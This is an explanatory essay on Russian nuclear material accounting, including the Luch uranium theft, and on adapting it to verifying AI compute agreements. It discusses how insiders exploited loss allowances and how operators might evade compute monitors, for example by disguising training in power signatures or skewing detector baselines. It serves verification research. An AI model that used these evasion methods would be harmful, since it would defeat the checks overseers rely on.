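The Soviet Union produced about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 145 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Foreign inspectors saw almost none of it, and the plants that handled it did not measure their losses. Russia began replacing this accounting system in the 1990s with American help, and had not finished decades later.

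### Personal responsibility and allowed losses

According to *Developing a nuclear material control and accounting system in Russia* (Kovchegin, 2013), when material arrived at a Soviet plant, one employee became personally responsible for it. That employee carried out a processing step, then handed the material and the responsibility for it to whoever did the next step.

Soviet accounts mainly recorded the monetary value of nuclear material and how that value changed during processing. Staff checked the material's mass and isotopic composition only to make sure that the final product met its specification. Accounting by value works for fuel assemblies, which staff can count, but not for powders and solutions, because a financial ledger makes no allowance for measurement error. Even the periodic stocktakings relied on the documents that came with each product.

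Each processing step had a standard "irretrievable loss", the amount the plant expected to lose. Managers compared what went into a process with what came out. If the shortfall was smaller than the standard losses for all the steps combined, nobody investigated.

Suppose a process takes in 100 kg of HEU and has a loss allowance of 1 kg, but loses only 0.4 kg. A worker can take up to 0.6 kg without causing an inquiry, and knows this in advance. In a plant with measured accounts, staff would find the 0.4 kg in scrap and waste, and the stolen 0.6 kg would show up as material unaccounted for (MUF). If measurement error gives the MUF a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, and the plant accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm is 91%. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, it is 33%.

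Managers added the allowances for each step together, so a thief could take more from a longer process without exceeding the total. With five such steps in a row, the total allowance would be nearly 5 kg and the real loss about 2 kg, so someone working at a single step could take almost 3 kg.

A 1999 review by the US National Academies, *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia*, describes the records as mostly handwritten and not always complete or easy to retrieve. (MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting.) In one case, the books listed HEU as low-enriched uranium. Some plants reportedly kept a reserve of material off the books to ensure they could always meet their production quotas. A generous loss allowance would have made such a reserve easy to build up, and theft from it would not have shown up in the accounts.

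### Why it was tolerable before 1991

The Soviet state relied on controlling people to prevent nuclear theft. The most important sites were in closed cities, which outsiders could not enter without permission and residents could not freely leave. The security services watched the workforce closely, and the state restricted travel between regions and across borders. Nuclear workers also lived much better than most Soviet citizens, so they had more to lose. A worker who stole 0.6 kg of HEU would have had to get it out of the city and find a buyer in a country where few people could meet foreigners.

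Kovchegin considers the system adequate for a state with tightly controlled borders. This is plausible, but the accounts can't confirm it, because thefts within the allowances would not have shown up in them.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed most of these controls. Borders opened and inflation wiped out salaries. The nuclear ministry told its institutes to earn their own money, and they gave low priority to work that brought in no income, such as accounting. Guards whose pay had become uncertain left for private security firms, according to the National Academies.

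Victor Mikhailov, the minister for nuclear energy, acknowledged the change later in the decade in an interview published with Yevstafiev's *NPT Globalization and New Models for Nonproliferation Control*. He said that protection had once concentrated on intruders, and that thefts by employees who needed money were "a new situation for us".

### The theft at the Luch institute

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Potter and Sokova (2002) call the theft the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of weapons. The amount stolen was only about a twentieth of one significant quantity (SQ).

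Smirnov explained the theft in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. He weighed the uranium and kept its records himself. The allowance for irretrievable losses was about 3%, and he found that by wasting less, he could take about 1% a month without anyone noticing. He removed small amounts when his colleagues were out of the room. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag.

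Smirnov said the thefts lasted three and a half months, although other accounts give five. Camp counts 25 to 30 removals in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. Smirnov got the idea from a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1.2 kg of uranium, and he stopped when he thought he had about as much. Investigators later weighed his stock at 1,538 g. He had no buyer and hoped to get at most $500, which was two years' pay at the time, to spend on a refrigerator, a stove and repairs to his flat.

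The police caught Smirnov by chance at Podolsk station, as he was taking the uranium to a luggage locker in Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* dates the arrest to 9 October 1992. According to Smirnov, he had stopped to greet some neighbours, and the police arrested the whole group because they suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from a factory. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports instead that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. Camp writes that the institute had not noticed the theft of the uranium. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

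If Smirnov took 1% of the uranium processed each month, the total processed was about 150 kg. A 3% allowance on that would have been 4.5 kg, three times what he stole. At a plant that processed a tonne of the same uranium, the allowance would be 30 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity (SQ).

Camp calls the 3% limit unusually high and argues that a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would have helped detect the theft or might have prevented it. The two-person rule is probably the most important of these, because measured accounts would have been little use if Smirnov had still done the measuring. His job included weighing and recording uranium waste, according to PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, so he could have recorded the stolen uranium as waste.

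In the same year, employees at another plant, in Glazov, exploited the loss allowance to steal low-enriched uranium. Bellona, an environmental group, puts the amount at 300 kg. That is less than one SQ at any enrichment below 20%, but 200 times the weight of the uranium Smirnov took.

### Decrees, laws and American money

The Soviet Union had tried measured accounting on a very small scale. Under an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in June 1985, inspectors could verify one power reactor at Novovoronezh and one research reactor in Moscow. Both sites set up accounts that met IAEA standards. But the two reactors gave little practice with powders and solutions, where the old system was weakest.

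The United States and Russia first discussed joint work on accounting and protection in 1992, and projects began in 1994 after slow negotiations. One programme ran through the two governments, and another let American weapons laboratories work directly with Russian institutes, many of which had the same technical problems. The two later merged.

On 15 September 1994, President Boris Yeltsin ordered the government to create a state system of nuclear accounting, with federal rules, a national database, stronger inspections and modern equipment. He also told officials to consider making the work a budget priority. In November 1995, the law on the use of atomic energy defined the purpose of accounting as determining how much material was actually at each location and preventing its loss, unauthorised use or theft. It made each site's operator responsible, whereas the Soviet system had relied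 on whichever worker held the material at the time.

The United States spent about $340 million on the programme from 1993 to 1998, according to figures in the National Academies review. The money paid for fences and alarms as well as accounting. Mikhailov estimated that foreign aid covered 25% to 30% of Russia's spending on such improvements, and said that 80% of the American money went to American developers.

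Kovchegin considers training perhaps the most important part of the cooperation, since instruments are useless if staff cannot operate them. The two countries agreed in March 1994 to set up a national training centre, which by 2013 offered more than 30 courses and taught several hundred people a year. Two universities added degree programmes, and Kovchegin graduated from one of them.

By December 2011, Russian sites had 1,188 pieces of measuring and barcode equipment, including scales, gamma spectrometers and neutron counters. The US Department of Energy had paid for most of it. The sites needed another 143 pieces, not counting replacements for worn-out equipment, and most sites expected the United States to keep paying. This dependence was a weakness, because instruments soon become unreliable without spare parts or calibration.

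### The national database and the missing first inventory

The Federal Information System, which Russia began building in 1996, collects reports on civilian nuclear material from sites across the country. Trials showed that most sites could not afford to report in the detail the designers wanted. Each site therefore combines several material balance areas into a larger "reporting area" and sends only the totals to Moscow. The details stay at the site, where inspectors can ask for them.

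Combining the accounts of several areas makes losses harder to see. If one workshop is 2 kg short and the next has 2 kg too much, the total shows no difference. The cause may be harmless, such as a container moved from the first workshop to the second without being recorded, or a thief in the first may be relying on an error in the second to hide the loss. Kovchegin notes that nobody routinely checked the quality of the underlying data, and that some sites still reported on paper in 2013.

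The opening figures were a more serious problem. A new accounting system should start from a complete measured inventory, but only a handful of Russian sites had done one, mostly for individual areas at research institutes with little material. The large production sites, which held dozens of tonnes, had not done one, partly because it would have taken so much time and staff. The authorities decided that the Soviet records were good enough to use as a baseline.

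A false opening figure can remain in the books for decades. Suppose the Soviet records for a vault show 500 kg of plutonium, and the first measurement, 20 years later, finds 490 kg. Someone might have stolen 10 kg in 1993, or the 10 kg might never have existed. An unrecorded reserve of 10 kg, however, could cover up a theft of the same size.

### The accounting rules of 2001, 2005 and 2012

The central regulation is the Basic Rules of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control, which Russia first issued in 2001 and revised in 2005 and 2012. A site that breaks them can lose its licence. The third version took two and a half years to come into force after its draft was published, mainly because the drafters and the Ministry of Justice misunderstood each other's requirements.

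Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, published that version as *The Basic Rules of Nuclear Material Record and Control* (2012). The rules require sites to base their accounts on measurements or on calculations supported by experiments. Sites must take a physical inventory every two months in areas with the most sensitive material and at least once a year elsewhere. American plants with similarly sensitive material normally take one every six months. At least two people must be present whenever anyone enters a room where sensitive material is stored or works with the material there.

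The inventory difference in the Russian rules is the MUF with its sign reversed, so a shortage is negative. The site must treat the difference as an anomaly if its size exceeds the lowest of several limits:

- three standard deviations of the difference
- 2% of the material processed and measured, or 3% at research facilities
- a fixed amount, such as 3 kg of plutonium or 8 kg of uranium-235 in areas with sensitive material

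The percentages resemble the old loss allowances, but they apply to what is still unaccounted for after staff have measured or estimated the waste. A site also cannot use them to justify a difference larger than three standard deviations. The fixed amounts stop the limit from growing with the size of the plant, but they could cause many false alarms. If the standard deviation for plutonium is 3 kg, about a third of balances will exceed a 3 kg limit when nothing is missing.

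Smirnov's theft would still have been difficult to detect under these rules. Suppose he had taken his 1.5 kg in equal parts over two inventory periods, with 75 kg of uranium processed in each and a total error of 0.5%. The standard deviation would be 0.375 kg and the alarm limit about 1.1 kg. Each period's loss would be 0.75 kg, which is below that limit.

| Method | Chance of detecting the theft |
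|---|---|
| Soviet loss allowance of 3% | None |
| Each of two inventories tested separately | 29% |
| The two differences added and tested together | 43% |

The last two figures assume that the errors in the two periods are independent and that someone other than the thief does the measuring.

### What remained weak by 2013

The 2012 rules did not require trend analysis, such as adding up the differences from successive inventories. Kovchegin says some of the gaps exist partly because sites could not have met stricter requirements. He also identifies three areas that needed much more work.

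The first was measurement methods, dozens of which were still lacking. Russian law requires the industry to test each method's accuracy and certify it for a particular task, and plants with unusual equipment or material may need their own methods. A plant might therefore own a good neutron counter but have no certified method for measuring scrap with it.

Statistical analysis was another weakness. Kovchegin writes that the 2012 rules required it after each inventory but set no specific criteria. This seems too harsh, because the rules do contain numerical alarm limits, and the regulator, Rostekhnadzor, had already issued a guide to statistical methods, *Provision on Application of Mathematic Statistics Methods* (2011). But the main limit is three standard deviations, which a site can apply only if it can calculate its standard deviation properly. Several sites were developing methods, which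 Kovchegin expected would take several years to test and introduce.

Finally, Russia lacked detailed rules for evaluating whether a site's accounting system actually worked. Regulators were still drafting them, with American support.

American reviewers had been more critical in the 1990s. According to the National Academies, the Department of Energy's list of deficiencies at the start of 1998 included seals that could not guarantee timely detection of tampering, poor measurement of waste, scrap and hold-up, and accounts that could not detect a loss or show where it had happened. The department thought more than 400 buildings needed better systems and had reached every building at very few sites. During that year's economic crisis, some guards left their posts to look for food, and the department spent about $600,000 on emergency help over the winter.

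The same review reports that Russian officials had acknowledged about two dozen thefts and attempted thefts of nuclear-related items, the last in 1994. The end of known thefts could mean that security had improved, or, as the review warns, that later thefts may have gone undetected. That warning seems right, because police caught the country's best-known nuclear thief while looking for something else.

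Later seizures support it. In 2011 a sample of HEU turned up in Moldova, the third case in a series spanning more than a decade. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reports that in all three cases the uranium appeared to come from the same restricted military site in Russia. The samples do not show when the material left the site. It may have been stolen in the early 1990s, and someone may still have more of it.

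### After the cooperation ended

The agreement behind the American programme expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. The two main reasons Russia gave for not extending the original were that it could now pay for its own security and that it no longer accepted the liability terms. A third reason, which officials rarely gave in public, was that American visitors might learn secrets.

*Current Challenges in U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Kovchegin, 2014), a paper for a conference in October 2014, found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine had had surprisingly little effect on the programme and that the United States and Russia were still signing contracts. Russia suspended nearly all the work that December. *Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2017) cites political tension, concern about visits to sensitive sites, and Russian resentment at being treated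 as a weak country in need of help as reasons.

By then the two countries had improved security or accounting in about 210 buildings. Bunn and Kovchegin judge Russian material to be much better protected than 25 years earlier, and some Russian practices, such as unannounced security tests, to be arguably better than American ones. But they found that the two-person rule did not require the pair to stay within sight of each other. Russian plants were also still processing tonnes of weapons-usable material in bulk every year, and their accounting needed more work to detect repeated small thefts. Joint projects on that problem stopped when cooperation ended.

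The regulator has since addressed some of the gaps. A guide for the 2012 rules, Rostekhnadzor's *Recommendations on Accounting of Nuclear Materials During Their Physical Inventory*, explains how to calculate the standard deviation and add up inventory differences over time. In its example, none of the 13 monthly differences is larger than about 2.2 standard deviations, so none would exceed the three-deviation limit. But most are shortages, and all 13 add up to 9.4 standard deviations. Independent errors would typically produce a total of about 3.6, so the drift deserves investigation. Sites may use other methods if they can justify them.

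The guide also shows how much the Russian system relies on seals. In another example, staff check whether 8 kg of uranium-235 is missing from a store of 1,000 sealed items containing 1 kg each. If the seals are intact, they need to measure only 83 items, which gives a 50% chance of detecting the loss. A 95% chance would require measuring 313. If a video system has also monitored the store, 36 are enough. These smaller samples are reasonable if the seals are hard to defeat, but the Department of Energy had doubted in 1998 that they were.

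The regulator, Rostekhnadzor, issued *Рекомендации по организации и проведению административного контроля* (2018), a guide to management checks on nuclear accounting, for evaluating sites' systems.

The Stimson Center assessment from about 2021 found that Russia could afford adequate security and was still improving it, but that sites were slow to adopt trend analysis. Some material had still never been physically measured, especially old stocks at small research facilities. This assessment and the earlier ones rely heavily on people who worked on the American programme, and since 2014 those people have had to judge from published rules, purchasing records and interviews.

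The current regulation is Rostekhnadzor's *Basic Rules on Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* (2019), which replaced the 2012 version. Its latest amendments took effect on 11 May 2025. It applies to every organisation that produces, uses, stores or transports nuclear material, except for material in nuclear weapons and military reactors, which is accounted for separately. Under the 2012 rules, a site removed material from its civilian books when the material went into a warhead and added it back if it returned to peaceful use. Kovchegin found no detailed public procedures for how the two sets of books interact, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone would notice a mismatch between the amount removed from one set and the amount entered in the other.

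## Counting AI chips and balancing declared compute

AI chips can be counted as individual items, like numbered fuel assemblies. Computation is more like plutonium powder, because its total can only be estimated. Applying nuclear accounting to AI would therefore require two accounts, one for the chips and one for the computation they do.

### An inventory of chips

A chip account could start with a registry that lists every chip's serial number, owner and location. Whenever a chip was sold, the seller and the buyer would each report the transfer, so any mismatch would be visible. Each data centre would also count its chips at intervals and compare the result with the registry, as a nuclear site compares its stock with its records.

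*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA verification tools with possible AI equivalents. The counterpart of the physical inventory listing is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which an AI developer or data-centre operator would give a central authority a confidential list of its chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now, because it needs an authority with the power to demand it. He rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The low rating reflects politics more than technical difficulty, since operators presumably know what hardware they own.

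Checking such a report would take much less sampling than checking a plutonium store. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips, but its operator has sent 10,000 of them to a secret site. By the IAEA's formula for item monitoring, an inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If the operator had sent away only 100, the inspector would have to look for about 2,950 to have the same chance.

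The small sample is enough only if small losses do not matter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. They point out that 100 high-end consumer gaming chips have as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A rule that covered tens of AI chips would therefore have to cover gamers too.

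To keep chips from disappearing before they reach a data centre, Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Inspectors would check where these chips are and who owns them, perhaps using cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips already in use are a problem because someone would have to trace them retroactively.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence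 bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill would allow inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

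*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would be one way to meet it. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits may be predictable, which would give operators time to move chips before auditors arrive. The objection seems sound, and the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections for the same reason. Only the audits, of the options in the bill, resemble a physical inventory, while a company attestation is a declaration that someone still has to check.

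A complete chip inventory would be enough to verify a limit on how many chips a country may own, but it would not show what the chips were doing, because a chip in its declared rack can still run an undeclared program.

### The compute balance

Compute accounting means checking that declared and verified uses add up to nearly all the computation the chips did. The balance is

unaccounted compute = total compute − verified declared uses

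According to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator would mainly argue that too few unverified chip operations remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computation because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas electricity has many other uses, and datasets and algorithms are easy to hide.

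Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition. At their peak rate for 30 days, the chips would do 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real programs leave parts of a chip waiting for data, and large training runs commonly reach about half the peak, which gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips actually averaged 45% or 55% of their peak, the estimate would be wrong by 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for a large training run.

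A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* An operator who could hide 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month would pass that threshold in about eight months.

Error in utilisation affects the compute balance in the same way that sigma-MUF, the standard deviation due to measurement error, affects a plutonium balance. If the standard deviation of utilisation is five percentage points and the verifier accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier has only a 26% chance of detecting 1.3 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP. The chance rises to 95% if 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP are hidden. To have a 95% chance of detecting the smaller amount, the verifier would need to reduce the standard deviation to about 1.5 points.

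If each chip's estimate had an independent error of five points, the average over 100,000 chips would typically be wrong by less than 0.02 points. But a verifier would probably make the same assumption about efficiency for every chip, so the error would be systematic and would not average out.

Chip time also can't be measured after it has been used, whereas staff at a fuel plant can open the gloveboxes and look for missing plutonium years later. Only the records and results of the computation remain, such as saved copies of a model, and a verifier can check these by running parts of the work again.

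### Model FLOP, hardware FLOP and three estimates

Two correct counts of the operations in the same training run can differ. Model FLOP are the distinct operations that the training method requires. Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips carry out, including repeated ones. Developers often have chips recalculate intermediate results during training because storing and fetching them would be slower or take too much memory.

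Suppose each training step needs one unit of computation to run data through the model and two to work out how to adjust the model. If the chips repeat the first unit to save memory, they do four units of work by the hardware count but three by the model count, which leaves out the repetition. Chips running at 60% of their peak by the hardware count are then running at 45% by the model count. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, the two counts are normally the same.

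Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the balance.

| Method | Total | Part explained by declared work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient programs | Hours that chips were active | Hours an efficient operator would need for the declared model FLOP | The best achievable utilisation |
| Estimate operations from measurements | Hardware FLOP, from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP, plus an agreed allowance for repetition | Energy per operation, and how much work the chips repeat |
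| Match physical patterns | Hours that chips were active | Hours in which power or data traffic looked as expected | Whether other work could produce the same pattern |

With the efficiency method, the verifier only needs to know how long the chips were active, which electricity meters on the servers could show. The example data centre has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose its operator proves that it did 1.17 × 10²⁶ model FLOP of declared work, and the verifier thinks a good operator reaches 50% utilisation. The declared work accounts for 64.8 million chip-hours and leaves 7.2 million unexplained. This gap would appear if an honest operator's programs reached only 45%, or if the declared programs reached 50% and the operator used a tenth of the chips for something else.

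If the verifier assumes 45% instead, the gap disappears in both cases. A high assumption therefore produces false alarms, and a low one makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what engineers have achieved with similar programs and chips, and helping honest operators reach that level. The remaining error could still be significant.

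Estimating operations from power avoids guessing how well the programs run, but the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature. Repeated work adds another error, and in the training example it makes up a quarter of what the hardware does. That quarter looks undeclared if the verifier makes no allowance for it, but if the verifier does, an operator who doesn't need the repetition can use a quarter of the computation for something else. The agreement could forbid repetition, but that would make training considerably less efficient.

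A few ordinary meters could measure the power use of a whole data centre, but their readings would include cooling and other equipment, so the verifier would have to subtract an estimate for these. Sensors on individual chips would be more accurate, but covering the world's AI chips would take millions of sensors.

### Checking declarations by running them again

Subtracting a declared use from the total makes sense only if the work took place. To check this, the verifier can use partial re-execution, which means repeating random parts of the work to see whether the results match. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, reruns training from the earlier one with the declared data and program, and checks whether this produces the later one. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of users' requests.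 Some scientific simulations also save their state at intervals, so the same method would work for them.

The verifier would do this on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides have physically secured. The operator controls what information leaves the cluster, and the verifier makes sure that nobody has tampered with the machines.

Suppose 5% of the segments between checkpoints in a training run are false. A random sample of about 60 gives the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the run has 1,000 segments or 10,000. For a run that occupied all 100,000 chips for 30 days, repeating 60 of 1,000 segments would occupy 6,000 similar chips for a month, while repeating 60 of 10,000 would occupy only 600. Saving checkpoints more often therefore reduces the compute needed for verification but requires more storage.

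Results may not match exactly even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference exactly repeatable at low cost, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, the verifier may have to measure the normal variation and look for larger differences. This resembles comparing a shipper's plutonium measurement with the receiver's.

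A matching segment does not prove that the whole declaration is true, because an operator might construct records that pass the test. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data. Researchers have done only limited testing of these methods. The verifier must also check that the operator has not exaggerated how much computation its declared work used, since the excess would hide undeclared work, just as an inflated waste figure hides a plutonium theft. Checking programs for unnecessary operations appears to be the hardest part of this.

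### Counting operations inside the chip

Chips could record their own computation more precisely than an outside meter could. Many already have performance counters, and security features could make them sign a record of each program they run. Baker and colleagues think such features might eventually give the smallest errors of any method. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate secure processor that would issue "receipts" showing what data a chip had processed and how. Preventing people from hiding extra computation in what looks like training data is still an open problem, so even accurate receipts might not reveal the purpose of the work.

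The operator controls the chips, which makes their readings hard to trust. Kimpson and colleagues note that trustworthy readings would require tamper-resistant connections and monitoring software that do not yet exist. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own related security features and those of its competitor AMD. If a flaw is built into the hardware, replacing the chips may be the only remedy. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Outside sensors are less precise, but operators can add them to existing data centres.

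### How much computation a power meter can rule out

In their study of power draw, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden computation that a perfect power meter could not rule out. They expressed it as a fraction, β, of what the chip could do at its peak rate in the same period.

Two things limit hidden work. It has to fit within the energy that honest work might plausibly have used, and the chip must have time for it. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, β is the smaller of

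h × (range of energy per declared operation ÷ energy per hidden operation) + overhead allowance

and

(1 − h) × relative speed of hidden operations

The overhead allowance covers uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it is not calculating. Declaring more work makes undeclared work easier to hide but leaves less time for it.

The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. One type of declared operation used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the least energy-intensive hidden operation used 0.51. The overhead allowance was about 0.26, and hidden operations could run twice as fast as declared ones. With these values, β is largest when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, where both expressions give 1.16. β can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the slower type of operation.

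This is an upper limit that assumes every uncertainty favours the operator at once. In a practical test, the researchers matched the energy use of an honest run while hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Further information lowers the upper limit.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden computation, as a share of capacity |
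|---|---|
| Power use and the type of arithmetic in the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

The limit drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet provide. Without it, the limit stays at about 1. The researchers also had to assume how closely the verifier's chips would match the operator's.

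If the lowest figure applied to the example data centre, up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could still be hidden in 30 days, slightly more than the five-point error in utilisation accounts for. At 41% of capacity, up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be hidden. These numbers are only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and did not do the calculation for a whole facility.

Better instruments would let the verifier reduce sigma-MUF but not β, which is already calculated for a perfect meter. The uncertainty comes from the operator's choices about how to run the chip.

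### Detecting training in power and current

If an agreement forbids all training at a site, a verifier may not need to know exactly how much computation took place there. It can instead look for the characteristic rhythm of training. In large training runs, many chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Their power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange.

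Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), using simulated power readings for a whole facility. Their detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a rhythm that persists from one piece to the next, even if its speed gradually changes. They compared 200 recordings that included a large training run with 200 in which inference replaced that run. Both sets also contained some smaller training jobs.

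With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of the training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm found 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

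The researchers also simulated eight ways to disguise training. Only extreme versions of one method hid training from the detector in most five-minute recordings, and the most effective version hid it in 73% of them. When the researchers combined a day's results, they detected 87% of runs that used this disguise, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But longer observation would not have helped them detect about one run in eight.

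In small experiments, training with the disguise also took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. That would strain an operator with few spare chips, although nobody has measured the increase for a very large model.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part came from an earlier model based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Batteries or other energy storage might flatten the power readings, and ordinary programs with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. If the agreement allows some training, the detector cannot show whether a particular run is within the limit, so it can support a compute balance but not replace one.

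Experiments on single chips give more direct evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) collected five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of disguised ones. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% for one kind of disguise. A second test raised that rate to at least 98%.

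That classifier learned from examples of training, whereas Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector from examples of permitted work and treated anything different as suspicious. This is close to the pattern-matching method in the compute balance. Kimpson clamped a sensor to one of an H200's power cables and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running inference or training a model. The detector examined the current in overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows did not resemble the permitted work.

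It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It ran inference for only about half an hour, so the data are consistent with up to about six false alarms an hour during inference.

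A false-alarm rate that is low for one chip could be unmanageable across many chips. If each of the 100,000 chips in the example had its own detector and gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 alarms an hour. They would have to combine the readings or look for suspicious activity on many chips at once.

The detector's accuracy also depends on the recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of those recordings, the detector gave an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. These alarms were a nuisance, but they could at least alert the verifier to a problem. With a different error in the recordings, the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes and gave no alarms during permitted work. An operator might cause a similar failure deliberately by running prohibited work while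 the verifier makes the recordings.

Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the detector with known training. Testing the detector is like checking a plant's scale with a standard weight. The test should resemble the hidden work that verifiers want to catch, because a faulty detector may still recognise ordinary training. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. An operator that serves many models would have to declare a much wider range of work and let the verifier record it.

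### When the balance does not close

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which requires an investigation but does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, from the mildest to the most severe:

- ask the operator or its government for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts
- investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by repeating more of its declared work
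- use methods that the agreement would not normally allow, such as letting people read the operator's programs
- demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation
- impose part of a penalty, so that a country cannot profit from many small ambiguous violations

In the example with 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours, the operator might claim that its programs ran inefficiently. The verifier could ask for the programs and rerun them to see whether they reach only 45% utilisation. The rerun would be good evidence if the operator had kept complete records, but it could not reveal work that the operator never recorded. A pause would prevent further violations at that site, but pausing 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 in a separate calculation.

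### Undeclared data centres

Compute accounting covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues based their framework partly on the IAEA's distinction between correct declarations and complete ones. They note that a dishonest government would cheat in whichever way was least likely to be caught. If it can hide a large data centre, better meters in the declared ones will not stop it.

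Finding hidden data centres therefore depends on other evidence. Tracking chips from the factory could show that some were missing. Intelligence agencies could look for the site, and employees might report it or give inconsistent answers in interviews. Large AI projects have involved many people, with OpenAI listing 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listing 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project might need fewer, especially as AI takes over more of the work. Satellite images can help, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because an operator might disguise or bury a building.

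Chips that disappeared before the accounts began are a particular problem, as unmeasured Soviet plutonium was for Russia. If the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate each matched a chip in the example data centre, they could perform about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at 50% utilisation. That is 45 times what a five-point error could hide in the example.

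## Keeping account of model weights

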